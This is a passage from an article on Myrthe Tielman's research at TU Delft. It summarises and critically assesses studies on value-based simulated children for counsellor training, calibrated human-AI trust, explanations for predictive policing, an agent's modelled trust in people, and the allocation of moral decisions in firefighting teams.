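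Lilobot uses a *belief-desire-intention* model, a common design for agents that reason about what to do. Beliefs are what the child takes to be true, desires are what the child wants, and an intention is the plan the child has currently settled on. What the trainee types changes the beliefs, and the intention may change with them. The new version adds values, each with a fixed strength, and *convictions*, which are fixed numbers for how far an action serves a value. The program scores each possible intention by multiplying belief, conviction and value, and adding up the results:

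U(I) = Σ (belief × conviction × value)

Lilo, one of the children, wants to hit the bullies back. Lilo values power (0.8) and security (0.7), and firmly believes that hitting back will look strong (0.9). Hitting back scores (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8) + (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.7) = 0.751, and walking away scores (0.4 × 0.5 × 0.8) + (0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7) = 0.37.

The trainee's task is to use *motivational interviewing*, a style of counselling that helps people find their own reasons to change, rather than to lecture Lilo. When the trainee asks what will happen after hitting back, Lilo becomes less sure of escaping punishment. When the trainee asks how else Lilo could show strength, the beliefs in favour of walking away grow. From the beliefs the paper lists at this point, the total for hitting back falls to 0.384 and the total for walking away rises to 0.494, so Lilo, who still wants to look strong, switches to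 this safer way of doing so. (The paper prints 0.512 for hitting back here and places the change one question later, but that total does not follow from the listed beliefs.)

The experiment had 193 participants, all recruited online and none of them selected for being helpline volunteers. Each spent 13 minutes with Lilo and 13 with Kai, a child who cares most about others and keeps the bullying secret to protect them. One group talked to the older children without modelled values, another to the children with values, and the last also received feedback explaining the child's reasoning. The average scores were as follows:

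| Measure | No values (64 people) | Values (64) | Values and feedback (65) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference people saw between the two children's values | 1.03 | 1.08 | 1.18 |
| Understanding of the child's situation (0 to 12) | 4.08 | 5.38 | 5.51 |
| Opportunity to align with the child's values (1 to 7) | 4.05 | 4.41 | 4.42 |
| Usefulness of the training (1 to 7) | 5.82 | 5.93 | 6.01 |
| Believability of the child (−3 to 3) | 0.94 | 1.48 | 1.34 |
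| Overall experience (−3 to 3) | 0.85 | 1.19 | 1.11 |

The clearest gains from adding values are in understanding and in the opportunity to align, where the team puts the probability of a real improvement above 99.9%. That probability is only 69% for recognising the values, or 90% when people also had feedback.

The gain in understanding is partly due to how the team measured it, because answers earned points for linking the child's decisions to the child's values, which is harder when the designers gave the child no values. The conversations with those children also followed different scripts, which may account for some of the difference. The team did not measure whether anyone became a better counsellor.

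Adding feedback to the values made little difference and, if anything, the children seemed slightly less believable. Al Owayyed and colleagues suspect that the feedback spelled out thoughts a real child would struggle to put into words.

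## Assistant professor since 2019, and research on trust between people and AI

When Tielman became an assistant professor at TU Delft in 2019, she stayed in the Interactive Intelligence group, but her main subject changed from values to trust. In August 2026, her page on the group's website, *Dr. Myrthe Tielman*, still listed her as an assistant professor and gave her subject as "mutual trust & understanding between humans and AI". She teaches human-computer interaction, collaborative AI and conversational agents.

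### Posts, programmes and doctoral students

In 2020 Tielman and Anahita Jamshidnejad of Aerospace Engineering began leading the AI*MAN Lab, which studies teamwork between people and AI. Its questions include how such teams can make the best decisions and how their members can best understand each other (TU Delft, 2020). The lab combines knowledge-based AI with control theory, the mathematics of steering a system such as an aircraft towards a goal. Control theory offers ways to make good decisions as conditions change. Jonker, who supervises doctoral research there, notes that a decision by either side can look illogical to the other if each considers only its own goals.

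Since 2020, Tielman has also taken part in Hybrid Intelligence, a ten-year Dutch research programme on combining human and machine intelligence that aims to extend human intellect rather than replace it. The Ministry of Education, Culture and Science funds the programme with a 20 million euro grant, awarded through NWO in 2019. According to VU Amsterdam's *How can we collaborate better with artificial intelligence?*, the VU computer scientist Frank van Harmelen works on it with colleagues from six other Dutch universities. Their projects include lifestyle advice for people with diabetes and a camera for microsurgeons that understands medical language. The team also started a conference on Hybrid Human-Artificial Intelligence, and Tielman was programme chair of the first edition in 2022.

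Besides her role at the Design for Values institute, Tielman lists membership of the TU Delft committee that reviews the ethics of research with human participants. The latest entry on that page is from July 2020, so either role may have ended since.

Much of the research on trust comes from doctoral students she supervised. Siddharth Mehrotra, at Delft from 2020 to 2024, studied how to design AI for appropriate trust, with Tielman and Jonker as supervisors. *Modelling Artificial Trust for Effective Human-AI Teamwork* (Centeio Jorge, 2026) is about an agent's trust in people. Centeio Jorge defended the thesis on 1 April 2026, with Jonker and Neerincx as promotors and Tielman as copromotor. Verhagen was due to defend *Transparent and Explainable Agents for Human-Agent Teaming* (2026) the following day, with Neerincx as promotor and Tielman as copromotor.

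### Appropriate trust and artificial trust

Researchers have never agreed on one definition of trust. In *Multidisciplinary perspectives on human-AI team trust*, Tielman, Bailey and colleagues (2026) take a common definition from earlier work, that trust is the attitude that an agent will help someone achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Trust is unnecessary if the outcome is certain or nothing is at stake. *Reliance* is the act of depending on the agent. Trust and reliance often occur together, but a driver who distrusts her navigation system may still follow it because she has no map.

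*Appropriate* trust matches the other party's trustworthiness, so it includes distrusting a system that doesn't deserve trust. People who trust a system too much use it for things it cannot do, and people who trust it too little don't use it when it could help. *Trust calibration* is the process of correcting such errors, usually through experience. A design that raises trust is therefore an improvement only if people trusted the system too little before.

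*Artificial trust* is an artificial agent's assessment of how far it can rely on a human for a task. In practice it is usually one or a few numbers that the program updates as it observes the person. Tielman and colleagues give the example of an agent that needs help and can ask either of two people. It makes sense for the agent to "distrust" the one who is busy and far away. The term is controversial, because some researchers hold that only humans can trust, and people may dislike a machine classing them as untrustworthy. Adding "artificial" is partly a way to avoid the first objection, since it allows the agent's model to differ from human trust.

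### Trust after a mistake

Verhagen, Marcu and colleagues (2024), in *The Influence of Interdependence on Trust Calibration in Human-Machine Teams*, examined whether people judge a machine more accurately when they depend on it more. Eighty people, most of them aged 18 to 24, played a simple two-dimensional game in which they had ten minutes to find injured victims and carry them to safety. Their partner was a virtual agent named RescueBot. The rules differed between four groups:

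- **Complete independence:** the person and the agent could each do everything alone.
- **Complementary independence:** only the agent could remove obstacles, and only the person could rescue victims.
- **Optional interdependence:** each could act alone, but acting together was four times faster.
- **Required interdependence:** they had to remove every obstacle and rescue every victim together.

Extreme rain fell three times during the game. Anyone who was not sheltering lost ten points, and the maximum score was 36. Before each shower, RescueBot advised players whether to take shelter or carry on. Its advice was right the first time, wrong the second and right the third, and it apologized for the mistake. After each shower, players rated their trust in RescueBot from 1 to 5. The last column of the table gives the correlation between these ratings and the share of RescueBot's advice that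 had been right so far (100%, then 50%, then 67%).

| Group | First rating | After the mistake | Last rating | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete independence | 3.91 | 3.24 | 3.69 | 0.42 |
| Complementary independence | 3.87 | 3.31 | 3.64 | 0.40 |
| Optional interdependence | 4.19 | 3.13 | 3.53 | 0.60 |
| Required interdependence | 4.14 | 3.01 | 3.73 | 0.69 |

The last rating was significantly lower than the first only in the two groups that could act together with the agent. Verhagen and colleagues interpret this drop as better calibration, because an adviser who has been wrong one time in three deserves less trust than one who has made no mistakes. The higher correlations also suggest better calibration.

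Of the four experiments described here, this one comes closest to showing that a design made trust more appropriate, although it still falls somewhat short. The groups that acted jointly started with higher trust and ended at about the same level as the others. The groups differed in how far their trust moved, but their ratings did not differ significantly at any of the three moments. A correlation can show that trust rises and falls with accuracy, but not that it is at the right level, and nobody knows which rating from 1 to 5 suits an adviser who is right 67% of the time.

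Chance may also have contributed. The reported averages imply that 18 of the 20 people in the required group followed the wrong advice, compared with 12 of the 20 in the group with complete independence. People who have just followed wrong advice have more reason to rate the agent poorly. The team found no significant difference in reliance between the groups, but one would have been hard to detect with 20 people in each.

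### Explanations in predictive policing

Learning from experience when to trust a system is slow and sometimes harmful. Designers often hope that explanations can teach people this sooner. Mehrotra, van Delden and colleagues (2025), in *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system*, tested this hope with predictive policing software, which predicts where crime is likely so that the police can decide where to patrol. Such software learns from past police data, and earlier research had found that it can keep sending officers back to the same neighbourhoods. The team studied only whether explanations help people judge the software, not the ethics of predictive policing.

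The participants were 12 retired Dutch police officers and 180 lay people recruited online. In each of eight rounds, they read investigation notes and chose one of several hotspots on a map for a patrol. They then saw a fictional AI assistant's choice and could keep their own, switch to the assistant's or pick another. Some participants got no explanation of the assistant's choice. Others got a text, a visual display or both, showing the assistant's confidence, the main factors behind its choice and a similar past case.

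The team measured appropriate trust in several ways. In one, they counted how often people followed the assistant when it was right and rejected it when it was wrong. In another, they checked whether people chose the assistant, believing it was better at the task than they were, in exactly the rounds when it was at least as trustworthy as they were.

No form of explanation improved any of these measures. Only the officers showed any sign of higher trust. On a scale from −100 to 100, those who got both text and visuals averaged 61, and the rest averaged 41. Mehrotra and colleagues call this increase significant in their discussion, but they report no test of it, and with 12 officers spread over four conditions, it could easily be due to chance. The higher trust also didn't come with better decisions. Explanations made no difference to trust among the lay participants, though they found the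 visual and combined versions more useful than no explanation.

In their comments, half of the officers wrote that they followed their own reasoning first and then looked at the assistant's recommendation. Twelve lay participants said they went along with the assistant when an explanation was hard to follow, which explanations are meant to prevent. The paper's title comes from an officer who thought no explanation could make up for a system's bias, which is arguably a case of appropriate distrust.

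However, the task made good judgement difficult. In real life nobody can know which hotspot was the right one, so the designers decided this in advance. They made the assistant right in four rounds and the notes right in five. The officers averaged four correct choices and the lay participants three, so anyone who always followed the notes would have beaten both averages. The designers also classed the assistant as highly trustworthy in four rounds and less trustworthy in four others, based on how much location data it had. It was right in two rounds of each kind, so even a perfect judge of its trustworthiness would not have known when to follow it. This weakens the first measure considerably. It doesn't affect the second, which compares trustworthiness rather than correctness, and the explanations failed on that measure too.

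### An agent that explains its trust in a person

An agent that works with people may also have to explain its assessment of them. *How Should Your Artificial Teammate Tell You How Much It Trusts You?* (Centeio Jorge, Dumitrescu and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical co-pilot program that correctly judges that the human pilot can't fly safely in fog, and calls for help. The pilot firmly disagrees. If the program explains its reasons, the pilot may understand the decision better or may take offence.

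The team built a model of artificial trust for another search and rescue game with a RescueBot. For each of three tasks (searching rooms, removing obstacles and rescuing victims), the agent adds up two beliefs:

trust in the person for a task = belief that the person can do it + belief that the person will do it

Both beliefs start at zero, and their total stays between −1 and 1. The person's actions then raise or lower each belief by 0.1, 0.2 or 0.4, depending on how much the action matters. The second belief also includes an adjustment for preference, which assumes that people prefer easier tasks. Lying about where a critically injured victim is lowers both beliefs by 0.4, so a single lie at the start of the game takes trust from 0 to −0.8. The agent tracks how consistent its observations have been and acts on its trust only once it has enough confidence in them, because otherwise it might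 give up on someone after one mistake.

The experiment had 120 participants in six conditions. In one, the agent did not communicate its trust. The other five differed in whether the agent used text or graphics, whether it gave reasons, and whether it communicated its trust continuously or occasionally. Five bachelor's students each designed and tested one of these five conditions as their final project.

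Every version with an explanation raised people's trust in the agent and their satisfaction, while a graphical display without reasons raised neither. This fits the team's worry that an agent's judgment of a person can be hard to accept without an explanation, and it suggests that designers who want an agent to disclose its trust in a person should also have it explain why.

But Centeio Jorge and colleagues set out to measure the effect on people's trust, not whether the agent deserved it. The designers chose the step sizes by hand, and the study had no independent measure of how trustworthy each player was. An agent that misjudged a player could presumably explain its view just as fluently, and the extra trust would then be misplaced.

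### Moral decisions in a burning building

Trust matters most when a wrong decision can kill people. In *Agent Allocation of Moral Decisions in Human-Agent Teams*, Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2025) studied who should make the difficult decisions in simulated firefighting, with tasks modelled on how the Rotterdam Fire Brigade works with its firefighting robot. One solution is for the agent to decide when little is at stake morally and to pass the decision to a human when more is at stake. The human can always overrule this division. The aim is *meaningful human control*, meaning that people remain in control of what the agent does and morally responsible for it.

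To divide decisions in this way, the agent has to estimate how morally sensitive a situation is. The team first asked firefighters which features matter most. They then had 54 people rate situations with different combinations of these features on a seven-point scale, and used the ratings to fit a simple statistical formula for each of four kinds of decision:

- whether to keep searching for victims or switch to putting out fires
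- whether to put out the fire first or evacuate first when someone with mild injuries is in a burning office
- whether to send in firefighters to find the source of the fire
- whether to send them in to rescue someone with critical injuries

Seventy-two people each worked with two agents, Brutus and Titus, one of which kept more decisions for itself than the other. In a third of the conditions, the agent did not explain why a decision went to the agent or the human. In another third, it showed which features had counted most. In the rest, it described the decision's possible consequences.

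People had more moral trust in the less autonomous agent, agreed more often with how it divided the decisions and had more meaningful control over it. Here, too, the design raised trust, but by giving the agent less to do. This doesn't show that either agent's moral judgement deserved that trust.

When the agent's explanations described possible consequences, people disagreed with it more and took more decisions back, especially in morally sensitive situations. The team had predicted that describing consequences would lower moral trust in the more autonomous agent, and they wanted explanations to make people aware of their own responsibility, not to win them over. Closer scrutiny when lives are at stake is what one would hope for from appropriate trust. But people who take over a decision don't necessarily make a better one, and someone who takes back every hard choice may trust the agent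 too little.

### The limits of simulated tasks

In all four experiments, the danger existed only on a screen. Losing ten points makes a person only slightly vulnerable, and each participant had only brief contact with the agent, while colleagues build trust over months. Few participants belonged to the professions in question. Those in the firefighting study, for example, came from the university and personal contacts, and most had a master's degree. Serving police officers were reluctant to join the policing study because of the discussions about the EU's AI Act, so its experts were all retired.

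Tielman has made much the same criticism herself. In the 2026 paper on team trust, she and her colleagues write that many studies take place in "dummy environments", which makes it hard to know what the results mean in practice. They call for more realistic tasks, risks and timelines, and for users and decision-makers to help design the studies. The paper grew out of MULTITTRUST, a series of three workshops in 2023 and 2024 that brought together computer scientists, psychologists, philosophers and others. Tielman helped to organise the third.

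Much of the paper is a list of open problems. One is that an agent can correct someone's excessive trust only if it can tell how much that person trusts it. It cannot keep interrupting with questionnaires, and behaviour is an unreliable guide because people sometimes rely on what they don't trust. Most research has looked for ways to raise trust, and much less is known about how to lower it. A deeper problem for artificial trust is that there is no objective measure of a person's trustworthiness to check the agent's estimate against. The paper suggests judging the agent by the results of its decisions instead, but acknowledges that good results do not always mean a good model of trust. It also suggests that it may be safer for an agent to trust people a little too much than too little, especially in moral decisions.

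A more recent experiment, *Understanding the Development of Multidimensional Trust in Social Robots*, does follow trust over several interactions. According to TU Delft's *M.L. Tielman*, 40 people did a card task with a robot that was either sociable or not, and rated their trust at three points. Trust in the robot's competence developed early, and emotional trust grew more gradually. The sociable robot scored higher on both. This conflicts with a hint from her first study, in which children seemed to trust the emotionally expressive robot less. But adults and children may differ, and being sociable involves more than showing emotion.

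### Public statements

In her research statement for TU Delft, Tielman describes an ideal world in which AI assistants earn appropriate trust, respect people's values, can explain their decisions, and understand the needs and abilities of the people they support. To get there, she wants to turn findings about human behaviour into technology, using knowledge-based AI, formal models, and methods from human-machine interaction.

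TU Delft's *Robot en mens leren van elkaar* (2020) summarizes an article in the Dutch IT magazine AG Connect in which Tielman and her colleague Catharine Oertel discuss how methods that learn from data and methods based on explicit knowledge can both make AI a better partner in interaction.

TU Delft also lists a January 2023 Museum Boerhaave podcast episode on how to keep self-learning AI under control and a December 2024 interview about trust in AI for the Finnish broadcaster Yle.
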